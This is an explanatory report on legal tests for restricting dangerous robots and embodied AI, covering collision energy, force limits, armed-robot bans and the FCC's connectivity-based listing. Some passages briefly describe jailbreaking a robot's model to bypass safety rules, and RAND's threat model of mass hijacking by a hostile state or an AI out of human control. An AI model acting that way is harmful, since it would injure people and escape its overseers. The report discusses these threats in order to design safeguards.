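# Legal boundaries for regulating dangerous embodied AI systems and robots

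## Embodied AI and what a legal boundary has to do

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine it controls. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots, inspection drones and humanoid household helpers. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom already regulate some of these machines, mostly through separate rules for cars, drones and factory equipment. A general-purpose robot that can work in a factory one day and a kitchen the next fits poorly into these categories. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which features of a machine, or of a group of machines, should trigger legal restrictions. Possible triggers include physical strength, connection to a network, access to manufacturing, and the number of machines working towards one objective.

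### Between the factory arm and the software agent

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place the technology at the overlap of industrial robots and software agents. A classical industrial robot, such as a welding arm, has a strong body but repeats a path set by an engineer, so it misses the workpiece if the piece is moved slightly. A software agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks on a computer, can handle situations nobody scripted but has no body. Embodied AI combines a robot's body with an agent's flexible decisions. Perlo and colleagues admit that the term is partly marketing, used to distinguish recent products from ordinary robotics, and many machines fall somewhere in between.

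*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four functions inside the machine. In a robot that carries boxes through a warehouse, perception software turns camera data into a picture of the aisle, planning software picks a route, control software drives the wheels, and monitoring software checks for faults. Developers increasingly replace the separate perception and planning stages with one trained model. Li and colleagues note that this makes the robot more efficient but harder to interpret, so it needs more testing once it is built. An inspector may no longer be able to examine the route planner separately.

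The boundaries of the definition are blurry. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that software agents can't manipulate objects directly but can still affect the physical world through intermediaries, for example by hiring a person or sending a design to a machine shop. *Physical AI* (2026) counts simulated agents as embodied because researchers use virtual bodies to study navigation and learning. Safety law can leave these out, since a simulated robot can't hit anyone. But it has to account for another kind of system the paper describes, in which sensing, decisions and movement are spread across a whole installation. In an automated factory, for example, the cameras, scheduling program and arms may come from different suppliers and still behave as one machine.

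Newer robots pose a distinct legal problem because their software can be reused across many machines. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, contrasts them with older automation, where engineers built each machine for a narrow job and improvements stayed local. A general AI model can run many tasks in many kinds of body, so one software update can change how machines behave across several industries at once. Liu calls this a potential, since most such systems are still in research, pilots or early commercial use. Lawmakers would also have to regulate these robots without a good count of them. Factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but the statistics don't show which of those robots run on general models.

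### Kinds of harm and sizes of harm

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four kinds.

Physical risk includes both deliberate harm and accidents. A malicious user might "jailbreak" the model, wording a request so that it bypasses the model's safety rules, and then have the robot run into someone. An accident can happen because the robot fails to understand a situation, for example when a humanoid sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Informational risk includes privacy violations and misinformation. A mobile robot is worse for privacy than a fixed camera because it carries its sensors from room to room.

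Economic risks include lost jobs, wider inequality, and the concentration of power among the machines' owners. Social risks include biased treatment, unclear responsibility for accidents, loss of trust, and unhealthy attachment to robots. Perlo and colleagues compared these risks with existing policies for classical robots, self-driving cars, and software agents, and found a significant lack of frameworks for job loss, inequality, power concentration, and attachment. This finding has limited relevance to a boundary around dangerous machines. Limiting a robot's design or numbers can prevent a crushed hand or a hijacked fleet, but it can do very little about wages or loneliness, which need other kinds of law.

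The taxonomy separates harms by kind and leaves their size open, and a legal boundary needs size as well. Three scales are useful.

The familiar scale of harm is injury by one machine, such as a robot dropping a load on a worker or a car hitting a cyclist. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of more industrial injuries after firms introduced AI-controlled robots, so there is already evidence of harm at this scale.

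In sabotage or spying through many machines, someone exploits a shared weakness to use a large number of robots, each of which may be almost harmless by itself. The FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, cited this risk when it barred new foreign-made robots from its approvals, quoting a government finding that hostile actors could use the machines to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". Evidence of a vulnerability is weaker than a series of actual attacks, but it is stronger than speculation because researchers have already jailbroken commercial robots.

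Catastrophe means deaths or loss of political control on a scale that courts, insurers and emergency services can't repair. Perlo and colleagues raise the possibility of a coup that relies on robots, and of leaders who suppress dissent with fleets of them. The research institute RAND proposed one set of limits in 2025 in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*. The case for such limits rests on argument about what future machines could do, with no record of past events to support it. It still deserves consideration, because a society can't wait for a few catastrophes to supply statistics, but the lack of a record makes it important to ask exactly which capabilities the argument depends on.

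### The legal tools

A legislature that wants to restrict a machine has five main tools, and existing law has examples of each.

- A ban forbids a product or practice outright. The EU's AI Act bans the untargeted scraping of facial images, for instance.
- A licence lets only qualified people or firms carry out an activity. Under EU drone rules, pilots of autonomous and other high-risk drones must pass courses in theory and practical skill.
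- Approval before sale puts the check on the product. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies generally from 20 January 2027, makes safety checks a condition of selling a machine.
- A technical standard describes how to build or test something safely. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, is the best-known example here. Standards are often voluntary, though a statute or a large customer can insist on them.
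- Liability makes someone pay after the harm. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, in the driver's place while a car drives itself.

According to Liu's account of the EU rules as amended in 2026, the AI Act's main duties for high-risk AI in already regulated products do not apply until 2 August 2028.

Liability law applies when no special rule exists, and it has one large advantage for ordinary injuries: nobody has to predict which machines are dangerous. The best-known account of why robots are hard for it to handle is Calo (2015), *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, which defined a robot as a system that senses, processes and acts on the world. This definition excludes a laptop with a camera, which doesn't act on the world, and a remote-control car, which depends on a human to do the processing. Calo identified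 three qualities of robots that would cause trouble for the law: embodiment, emergence and social valence.

American courts protected early software companies from most lawsuits, partly through a doctrine that limits claims for purely economic loss. Few people would think of suing Microsoft over a manuscript lost in Word, for example. The doctrine doesn't cover physical injury, so it doesn't apply when similar code controls a robot arm that hurts someone. But the injured person may still have trouble claiming under US product liability law, which traditionally applies to tangible things. Courts have refused to treat the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia as a defective product, and Calo thought they might or might not treat robot software the same way.

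Calo used "emergence" to mean useful behaviour that nobody predicted in detail. Suppose an owner tells a robot to clean, and it does so in a way that badly injures a visitor. Criminal liability requires a person who intended the harm or knew of the danger, and negligence requires one who should have foreseen it. If the makers designed the robot to find its own solutions, there may be no obvious person to hold liable. A patient injured during hospital treatment involving several robots may also struggle to show that any one defendant had exclusive control, which one traditional shortcut for proving negligence requires.

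Social valence is the tendency of people to treat robots as if they were alive. It matters less for a safety boundary, though it may affect how readily owners trust a robot.

Calo's doubt that machines would come near human intelligence in the foreseeable future now looks dated, but his legal argument never depended on it. The argument requires only a robot whose behaviour its owner can't fully predict, and such robots are now common. Calo also notes that a slight change of code can make two robots with the same body act quite differently. An inspector who examines only the body can therefore learn what a robot is able to do but can't tell how it will behave.

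Liability also weakens as the harm grows. After a single injury there is usually a claimant, a court and a firm or insurer that can pay. A hacker who takes control of 50,000 robots from abroad may never appear before a judge, and no company has the assets to compensate for a catastrophe. At those scales the law has to apply before the harm, through a ban, a licence or an approval, and officials need some feature of the machine they can use to decide when to act.

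### What makes a good test

A feature that does this job is called a test, or criterion. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) asked whether regulators should identify risky AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. They gave a qualified yes, and their reasons apply to robots with little change. A good test measures something that rises and falls with the danger. Officials can measure it at low cost, preferably before the product exists, and outsiders can verify the result. Firms can't easily evade the test without also making the product safer. The burden falls on those who can bear it, so the rule doesn't prevent much useful activity.

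These demands conflict. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises the issue of timing, which matters for robots. An engineer knows a robot's weight at the design stage, but nobody knows how many units will sell or what owners will ask of them until the robots are in use, when it is too late to impose a duty to design them differently. The report also warns against letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, citing an AI policy in New York that met with widespread "null compliance".

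Some tests measure the danger itself. For example, US law limits lead, which is poisonous to children, to 100 parts per million in children's products. More often the law has to use a proxy, an easily checked feature that stands in for the danger.

A speed limit, for example, is meant to reduce the chance that a driver will kill somebody. That chance depends on the road, the weather, the brakes and the driver's attention, and no instrument measures it directly. A roadside camera can measure speed, which is closely enough tied to the danger to be worth using. The limit is over-inclusive when it catches a driver doing 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone on an empty, straight road at dawn, and under-inclusive when it misses someone doing 28 on ice past a school gate. Li and colleagues give an example from automated driving, where a car may need to briefly exceed a very low limit in a parking area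 to avoid becoming an obstruction. They want regulators to move away from rigid rules and require a transparent order of priorities that puts safety above strict compliance.

That is a fair complaint about the hard cases, but abandoning numerical limits would make routine enforcement harder. A police officer can enforce a speed limit without reconstructing why the car did what it did, and with a learned model that reconstruction may be the hardest part. Road law uses a number for routine enforcement and a broader offence of dangerous driving for what the number misses, and there's no obvious reason why robot law should have to choose between them.

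How accurate a proxy needs to be depends on what it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a crude threshold does little damage if crossing it only requires a developer to register with the government, but that rules that stop a deployment need a careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks. Heim and Koessler similarly treat their threshold as a first filter that prompts closer examination and doesn't by itself determine what a developer must do. They do allow precautionary measures based on the filter alone, provided regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. This suggests that a robot's weight or the size of a fleet could reasonably trigger registration or inspection, but that an outright ban on the same basis would need much better evidence.

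Proxies also become outdated. Better algorithms get more capability from the same training computation, and better motors could make robots of the same weight more powerful. The California report therefore recommends authority to replace the metric as well as adjust the threshold.

### Five test cases

Any single test looks sensible next to the machine its author had in mind. Five invented cases make the comparison harder.

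- The vacuum is a 4 kg robot vacuum cleaner on a home Wi-Fi network. It might bruise an ankle. It also takes its sensors into every room it cleans, and it has a permanent route to the outside world.
- The offline humanoid weighs 60 kg and runs on an on-board model, meaning that the AI sits on the robot's own computer and needs no outside link. It has no radio. A technician updates it by cable, so it is disconnected while it works but its software can still change. A rule that restricted every connected robot would cover the vacuum and leave this machine alone.
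- The unstaffed factory consists of fixed arms and machine tools that make robot joints, with nobody on the line. The arms can't leave the floor they stand on, and with no workers nearby they have hardly anyone to injure. What might worry a regulator is the product. Perlo and colleagues list the question of whether embodied AI should be allowed to build more embodied AI among those that policy has not yet answered.
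- The drone fleet is 150 delivery drones under one operator. They are under common control: a single company, or whoever breaks into its systems, decides where all of them fly.
- The identical household robots number 10,000. They have separate owners, run the same software and have no contact with each other. Nobody directs them as a group, and no two of them ever exchange a message, but a dangerous fault in that software is present in 10,000 homes.

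## Limits on a robot's physical powers

The most direct way to restrict a dangerous robot is to limit what its body can do. Inspectors can measure a robot's weight, speed and force before any unit goes on sale. Mobility and dexterity are harder to measure but may matter more. Existing rules limit some of these features, mainly in drones and factory arms, and give a rough idea of how hard an impact regulators think people should have to tolerate.

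### Mass, speed and collision energy

A moving machine carries kinetic energy, and some of it goes into whatever the machine hits. The formula is

E = ½mv²

where m is the mass in kilograms, v is the speed in metres per second and E is the energy in joules. Because speed is squared, a robot that doubles its speed carries four times the energy, while a robot of twice the weight carries only twice as much. A weight threshold, such as the 4.4 pounds in the FCC's listing of foreign-made robots, is easy to check but ignores speed.

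US drone law comes closest to setting a legal limit on collision energy. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021), a rule from the US aviation regulator, covers drones under 55 pounds (about 25 kg) and sorts those that fly over people into four categories. A Category 1 drone weighs at most 0.55 pounds (250 g), including everything it carries. A heavier drone can qualify for Category 2 if its impact would injure a person less severely than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 joules). For Category 3 the figure is 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules), roughly the energy of a 1 kg steel weight dropped from 3.5 metres. eCFR's *Category 3 operations*, the US government's online text of the regulation, still gave this figure in June 2026.

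Category 3 drones are allowed the higher limit but can't fly over open-air crowds. They may stay above uninvolved people in the open only on closed sites where everyone has been notified. Drones in the first three categories can't have exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.

Three of the test cases can be set against the Category 3 figure, assuming that each delivery drone weighs 25 kg.

| Machine | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy | Compared with 34 joules |
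| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuum | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | 0.18 J | about 1/190 |
| Offline humanoid | 60 kg | 2 m/s | 120 J | 3.5 times |
| One delivery drone | 25 kg | 25 m/s | about 7,800 J | about 230 times |

The ranking is believable, but the middle row needs careful interpretation. A 70 kg adult walking at 1.4 m/s carries about 69 joules, twice the Category 3 figure, and people bump into each other in corridors every day without much harm. The FAA's thresholds limit the severity of injury, and a drone's total energy is only a starting point for estimating that. A drone that crumples on impact may transfer much less energy than it carries. The FAA therefore lets anyone propose a test method, and once the agency accepts it, an applicant can use it to show that a particular design stays under the limit. A law that capped a robot's kinetic energy at 34 joules would limit the humanoid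 to about 1.1 m/s, slower than most people walk.

Most of the energy a humanoid can release comes from falling over rather than from its speed. A 60 kg machine with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor releases about 530 joules when it topples, more than four times its kinetic energy at 2 m/s. A speed limit doesn't reduce the energy of a fall, and an emergency stop that cuts power to the legs could cause one. A wheeled robot with a low, heavy base may be much safer at the same weight and speed.

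An energy limit also addresses only how severe an accident is, not how often accidents happen. Several commenters on the FAA's draft rule complained that it gave too little weight to reliability. The agency agreed and added Category 4 for drones with an airworthiness certificate, which shows that the aircraft is reliable enough to fly safely. A delivery drone with 230 times the Category 3 energy figure could hardly meet the injury limit by using a softer frame, so certification is the more plausible route for a machine of that size.

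### Force, clamping and sharp objects

Kinetic energy is the energy a machine already has from its movement, but its motor can keep adding more. If a robot's 10 kg arm closes on someone's hand at 5 cm per second, the arm carries only about 0.01 joules, much less than the vacuum, but the motor can keep squeezing until something breaks.

Factory standards deal with physical limits better than drone law does, because collaborative robots work beside people without a fence and some contact is likely even in normal operation. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how researchers chose the limits. Depending on the risk in the workplace, the limit is either the point where pressure starts to hurt or where slight injury begins, such as swelling or a small bruise. To find the pain thresholds, the insurers' institute worked with the University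 of Mainz, using a small angular plunger to measure how much force and pressure people could tolerate on different parts of the body.

This standard is much stricter than the FAA's, which tolerates some injury. The difference seems reasonable, because a worker may touch the same robot many times in a shift, while nobody expects a drone to hit anyone in normal operation.

The results went into ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for industrial robot installations, has absorbed that specification. The standard distinguishes transient contact, a bump from which the person can recoil, from quasi-static contact, where the robot traps a body part. It makes the method for limiting power and force a formal requirement, but puts the pain thresholds for 29 body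 regions in an informative annex, so they serve as guidance. A legislature that wanted the thresholds to bind manufacturers would have to write them into law.

The physics shows why clamping needs separate treatment. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of these limits, gives the condition for a bump as ΔK ≤ U, where ΔK is the kinetic energy lost in the collision and U is the most that the body region may absorb. When two bodies that are free to move collide and don't bounce apart, the energy lost is ½μv², and μ combines the two masses:

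μ = (m_robot × m_body) / (m_robot + m_body)

Suppose the humanoid walks into a hand at 2 m/s with its full 60 kg behind the impact. A hand that can swing away has an effective mass of perhaps 0.6 kg, so the reduced mass μ is about 0.59 kg and the collision absorbs about 1.2 joules. If the hand is flat against a wall and cannot move, the hand, wall and robot must absorb up to 120 joules. For the same energy tolerance, the safe speed is then ten times lower.

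A robot's effective mass changes with its pose and direction of movement. An outstretched arm, for example, puts less weight behind a push than a whole body does. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* compares speed limits calculated from one constant mass with limits that account for these changes. Because a robot has no single safe speed that its maker could print on a label, an inspector has to test it doing particular jobs near particular parts of people's bodies.

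These limits also don't cover the machines likely to raise the most difficult cases. ISO's 2016 specification, *Robots and robotic devices*, applies only to industrial robots. iTeh Standards' *Robotics*, a related document on measuring contact forces, extends to professional service robots but excludes consumer and medical ones. Both documents acknowledge that their principles or methods could be useful elsewhere. A separate standard on the human body's thresholds has been in preparation since June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. Lawmakers could apply the factory limits to household humanoids, but they would first have to check whether figures meant for adults at work are suitable for toddlers at home.

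A robot that meets every contact limit can still be dangerous if it holds something sharp. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a weak, force-limited robot would still be acceptable if its job was to handle a knife. Ten newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, is a gentle push when spread over a square centimetre of rubber. The same force on a knife point of a tenth of a square millimetre produces a thousand times the pressure. Approval of the bare arm therefore doesn't establish that the arm is safe with a tool.

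### Mobility and dexterity

A robot with a weak hand can still open a valve, turn on a gas cooker, unlock a door or mix two cleaning products. The harm then comes from energy or chemicals that were already in the room. A litre of petrol contains about 30 million joules, nearly 4,000 times the energy of the delivery drone in full flight, and a robot needs very little strength to light it.

Collision limits are worth having because robots usually hurt people by colliding with them. But these limits are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, which depends more on what a robot can reach and what it can do there.

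A robot's mobility determines how many people and objects it can reach. The arms in the unstaffed factory may be the strongest machines in the five cases, but they are bolted to the floor, so a fence is enough to keep people away. A humanoid that can climb stairs and open doors can reach most places a person can. The delivery drones can't easily go indoors, but a fence won't stop them.

Dexterity determines how many nearby objects a robot can use. A robot vacuum has no dexterity. A factory's robotic arms may handle robot joints very precisely but be unable to use a door key, depending on their grippers and programming.

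Neither mobility nor dexterity has an obvious unit of measurement. An inspector can count a robotic hand's joints and measure its grip, but the hand's skill also depends on its software, and an update could suddenly give it new abilities. Regulators could instead test whether the robot can complete practical tasks, such as climbing a flight of stairs, turning a round doorknob, picking up a dropped key, or opening a child-resistant bottle. This test would be cheap to run, but it would only measure what the robot can do at the time. The law would therefore need to require a new test after a major update or judge the hardware by the best software available for it.

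### RAND's dangerous combination

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), the RAND report on limiting robots' physical powers, focuses more on a combination of powers than on any single one. Its worst case for national security is a robot with high mobility, dexterous hands and enough on-board computing to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

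Robots are computers with bodies, so people can hack them, and what a hijacker can do with a robot depends on its body. If many robots share a weakness, a hostile state or an AI out of human control could take over a large number at once, and a capable model would let each robot work out for itself how to carry out its orders. Vermeer and colleagues worry that a popular kind of robot could be "one software update or hack away" from use in something like an insurgency.

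The combination sorts the test cases in a way that collision energy can't. The delivery drone has by far the most energy, but it has no hands. The factory has hands but can't move. The vacuum can move around the floor, but it has no hands and probably couldn't run a large model. The offline humanoid has legs and hands and already runs its own model, so it meets the whole description if that model is capable enough. Its lack of a radio may make it harder to hijack, but doesn't change any of the three features. Each of the 10,000 household robots would be assessed separately, because the description doesn't depend on how many there are.

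The combination is incomplete as a legal test because Vermeer and colleagues set no threshold for mobility, dexterity or computing. Computing looks the easiest to measure, since chips have published specifications, but a limit on it would become outdated as algorithms improve, like the training thresholds for AI models. The argument also depends on AGI, and the RAND researchers acknowledge that experts disagree about when it will arrive. The claim about AGI matters mainly for harm on a very large scale, since a hijacked humanoid with a less capable model could still attack someone.

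Their main design proposal is called least functionality, a principle they take from cybersecurity. A system that lacks a function can't misuse it, so a robot should have only the hardware and software its job requires, and anyone who wants to add a capability should have to justify it. In practice a designer would

- leave out sensors the task doesn't need;
- choose motors with only as much speed and torque as the work takes;
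- limit the number of ways the limbs can move, and fit no hands at all to a robot that doesn't handle things;
- install only enough processing power for the intended functions.

Most of these limits are physical, which is an advantage because an attacker who controls the software can remove a speed limit written in software but can't make a small motor strong. Vermeer and colleagues compare a hacked Roomba, a popular robot vacuum, with a hacked humanoid, which they reasonably consider worse.

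### Does generality make a robot more dangerous?

Least functionality rests on a broader claim that general-purpose robots present greater risks than specialised ones. Vermeer and colleagues argue that a hijacker can do more kinds of harm with a robot that can do more kinds of work. They therefore want designers to favour specialised machines, and regulators to leave most of those machines alone.

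If two robots have the same weight and strength, the one that can also open doors and use tools is more useful to a criminal and harder to test. An engineer can test a lawnmower in most of the situations it will be used in, but nobody can do that for a robot whose owner may ask it to do anything.

Generality increases the variety of harms a robot can do, but the worst of those harms may still be smaller than what a large, fast, single-purpose machine could do. A car is a specialised machine and can kill a dozen people. The delivery drone does one job and carries 65 times the humanoid's energy.

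In RAND's worst scenario, robots, self-driving vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping capacity. Vehicles, which are among the most specialised robots, do nearly all the work in this attack. General-purpose robots might help to load the explosives, but people could do that too. If the scenario supports any physical limit, it is one on heavy vehicles and large drones near fuel tanks. Vermeer and colleagues do suggest a narrow ban on large autonomous drones that could cause great damage by crashing.

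Specialisation also has a security drawback. A household that can't buy one general robot may buy a vacuum, a mower, a kitchen arm and a lifting aid, perhaps from four companies with different records on software updates. Each is less useful to an attacker than a humanoid would be, but the attacker has more devices to break into. Which arrangement is safer depends on how well the companies maintain their products, and the RAND report contains no data that would settle the question.

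The strongest objection to restricting general robots is economic, and Vermeer and colleagues largely concede it. They write that a robot's usefulness and its capacity for harm rise together, because an attacker exploits the same abilities that the owner paid for. A robot that can't hold a knife, for example, can't chop vegetables. Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they find few, if any, ways to restrict combinations of abilities everywhere without an economic cost. They would mostly vary the restrictions by site.

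The concession also exposes a weakness in least functionality. The principle limits a robot to what its intended use requires, but the manufacturer usually decides what that use is. If a company sells a humanoid for "housework", then legs, hands, cameras and a capable model are all necessary, and the principle excludes almost nothing. It works better on narrow products. If the maker of the 4 kg vacuum wants to add an arm that picks up socks, the arm changes what a hijacker could do with the machine. A regulator could reasonably ask the maker to show that the benefit justifies the added risk and that the arm is no stronger than lifting socks requires. Least functionality therefore seems sensible as a duty to justify additions, but if it determined which robots are legal, manufacturers could decide the outcome by how they describe their products.

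### Bans on armed robots

This trade-off mostly doesn't apply to weapons, because a household or delivery robot doesn't need to carry a gun to do its job. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that governments could ban weapons on civilian robots. They more firmly support banning armed, generally capable robots running AGI from all civilian settings.

Massachusetts has come close to a broad ban of this kind. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would make it a crime, punishable by at least 18 months in custody, to knowingly make, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robotic device fitted with a weapon. The earlier version that Wessling (2023) described in *Massachusetts legislature to consider bill banning armed robots* had fines of $5,000 to $25,000. The bill exempts the US military, the state's National Guard and defence contractors, and would let the attorney general grant waivers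 for education, entertainment or research on preventing weaponisation. Police could still use armed robots to dispose of bombs, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

The Massachusetts House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) records its referral to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means the next day. It was still there on 16 July, two weeks before formal sessions usually end, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*. New rules allow formal sessions after 31 July for bills in conference committees, which settle differences between the two chambers, as Healy (2026) reported in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*. H.5444 couldn't take that route by itself until the Senate had voted on it. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible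 Use of Robotics* (2026) noted that the ban could also be put into a larger economic development bill. The Senate had tried this in 2024, as Senator Michael Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences* records, but the state still had no such law when the House voted two years later.

Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) reports that supporters in the House cited two plots: a Tennessee man's preparations to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb in November 2024, and an Arizona teenager's plan to set off an explosive on a drone at a Phoenix pride parade. These cases show that the danger is real, but they are weaker evidence that a new offence is necessary, since the authorities caught both people under existing law. A ban would add most earlier on, by letting the police act against someone who sells or owns an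 armed robot before there is any plot to prove.

The bill's success would depend on its definition of a weapon. It covers devices "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury", with firearms, chemical irritants and explosives among the examples. A gun on a robot dog clearly counts. A kitchen knife in a humanoid's hand probably doesn't, because its designer meant it for preparing food. This keeps the law from banning cooking robots, but it also means that all five test cases are legal as they stand, including the humanoid that could pick up the knife.

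A second set of offences in the bill would cover part of that gap by forbidding anyone to use a robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain them. The rule on restraint may be too broad because the bill has no exception for medical care. It could apply to using a care robot to hold a confused patient still while a nurse changes a dressing.

Robot makers have been unusually willing to accept this kind of law. Mintz notes that six of them, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, pledged in 2022 not to weaponise their machines, and that Boston Dynamics later testified for the Massachusetts proposal. Their support fits the economic argument, since a ban on guns loses them few customers and protects the reputation of their other products. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* argues that pledges and terms of sale can't replace legislation.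 This is surely right, because a contract with Boston Dynamics doesn't bind someone who buys the robot second-hand.

Police use has caused more disagreement. A March 2021 proposal in New York City, which applied only to the police department, would have barred officers from using or threatening to use armed robots, and from using any robot in a way substantially likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The second prohibition would cover a robot that rams a suspect or carries a borrowed tool, which a ban on mounted weapons would not. Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed a bill on armed robots, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it would restrict useful police work too much. San Francisco's supervisors approved lethal police robots in 2022, then reversed themselves and voted for a temporary ban.

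Thirteen years of UN talks in Geneva have produced no binding treaty on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules but left open whether those rules would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026).

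## Network connectivity as a legal test

Rules about a robot's network connection affect whether anyone can hijack it remotely, while limits on its body reduce the harm a hijacker could do with it. Connection is also easier to check than dexterity, since an inspector can open the case and look for a radio. The United States made network connection part of a legal definition on 28 July 2026, when the FCC added foreign-made robots to its Covered List of equipment barred on national security grounds from receiving new authorisation. An EU law and a defence bill in the US House of Representatives also use connection as a test. The definitions differ, so a robot with a slow enough radio counts as connected under the EU law but not under the FCC listing.

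### What "connected" can mean

In the broad sense, a robot is connected if it can exchange data with another device or network, whether by wire or radio, constantly or intermittently. This definition covers at least five arrangements.

- A constant internet link. The vacuum sits on the home Wi-Fi and may exchange messages with its maker's servers all day. Anyone who runs those servers, or breaks into them, may be able to reach it from any country.
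- Local radio, such as Bluetooth, which typically works over some tens of metres. An attacker has to stand in the street outside or take over another device that is already close by.
- A wired link. The arms in the unstaffed factory might take orders from a scheduling program over network cables. Outsiders can reach them only if the factory's network joins the internet somewhere.
- An occasional update. The offline humanoid exchanges data only when a technician plugs in a cable. Nobody can steer it between visits, but whoever wrote the update has already settled a good deal about how it will behave.
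- Contact through another device. A robot that has only Bluetooth may pair with its owner's phone, and the phone is online. An attacker who controls the phone may not need the robot to have an internet connection of its own.

A law also has to specify whether it covers only robots that are connected or any robot that can connect. Suppose the vacuum's owner never gives it the Wi-Fi password. A test based on capability would count the vacuum as connected from the day it leaves the factory, while a test based on use would count it only once somebody enters the password, which takes a minute and which no official will see. The capability test covers some machines that never go online, but officials can apply it before sale and without monitoring people's homes.

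A legal test based on the capability to connect can reach quite far. The FCC listed robots on the same day as foreign-made power inverters, which convert direct current, such as that from solar panels, into alternating current. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) explains that the inverter entry includes an inverter built to accept a communications part, even if the basic model comes without one. The robot entry requires the machine to contain the part, so a robot sold with an empty slot for a radio card is probably not covered.

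### Why a link matters

The argument for the test is that a network connection lets outsiders command the machine, lets data out, and lets one fault reach many machines. The US government's finding raises similar concerns, including remote disruption, data theft and insecure over-the-air updates, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

Remote command matters mostly because it largely determines how many robots one person can hijack. How badly each hijacked robot can hurt someone depends on its physical power. Without a network link, an attacker has to visit every robot. At ten minutes each, hijacking 10,000 identical household robots would take about 1,700 hours and require 10,000 break-ins. If the robots share a link and a security flaw, hijacking all of them may take hardly more effort than hijacking one.

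The data argument doesn't depend on the robot's strength. A one-megabyte map of a home can be sent over a 200-kilobit-per-second connection in 40 seconds. A disconnected vacuum may store the same map, but a thief would have to steal the vacuum to get it.

Faults can spread without an attacker. If a manufacturer sends a bad update to every robot overnight, the robots in all 10,000 homes may have the same dangerous fault by morning. If it had to update them one at a time, it would probably hear complaints after the first few dozen and stop.

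But the manufacturer that can break 10,000 robots overnight can use the same link to repair them just as quickly, and the operator of the drone fleet can order all 150 drones to land when a storm comes in. Connection is therefore an awkward proxy for danger, because it adds some dangers and removes others, whereas extra speed nearly always makes a collision worse. A law that simply penalised connection could encourage companies to sell robots that nobody can repair or stop from a distance.

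A network connection alone does not make a machine dangerous, since ordinary printers have one too. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the government agencies behind the US listing focused on the combination of connectivity with detailed sensors, AI and physical mobility. The legal definition they wrote roughly follows that combination.

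### The US definition

The definition comes from a National Security Determination, a finding that a group of agencies convened by the White House sent to the FCC on 27 July 2026. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a law firm's summary, sets out the elements. An "advanced robotic device" is a mobile machine that meets all of these conditions:

- It is capable of locomotion, obstacle avoidance, navigation or movement on the ground. Humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots are the examples given.
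- It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, following commands, responding to sensor data, or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station or ground station.
- It has a sensor that can perceive its environment.
- It contains a component capable of a network connection, wired or wireless, of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction.
- It has software, on board or elsewhere, that controls its autonomous navigation, its perception, its data collection or its remote command. The trained weights of an AI model count as software.

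Including the dock in the weight seems odd for a safety rule. A 1.5 kg vacuum with a 1 kg dock is over the limit, even though the dock stays at the wall and can't run into anyone. But including it makes the rule harder to evade, because a manufacturer can't get under the limit by moving parts from the robot into its dock.

The threshold of 200 kilobits per second probably comes from telecoms law and has little to do with robots. The FCC's rules on communications networks use the same speed to define an advanced communications service. It is low enough to include almost every ordinary consumer connection. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, cellular and satellite connections all meet it.

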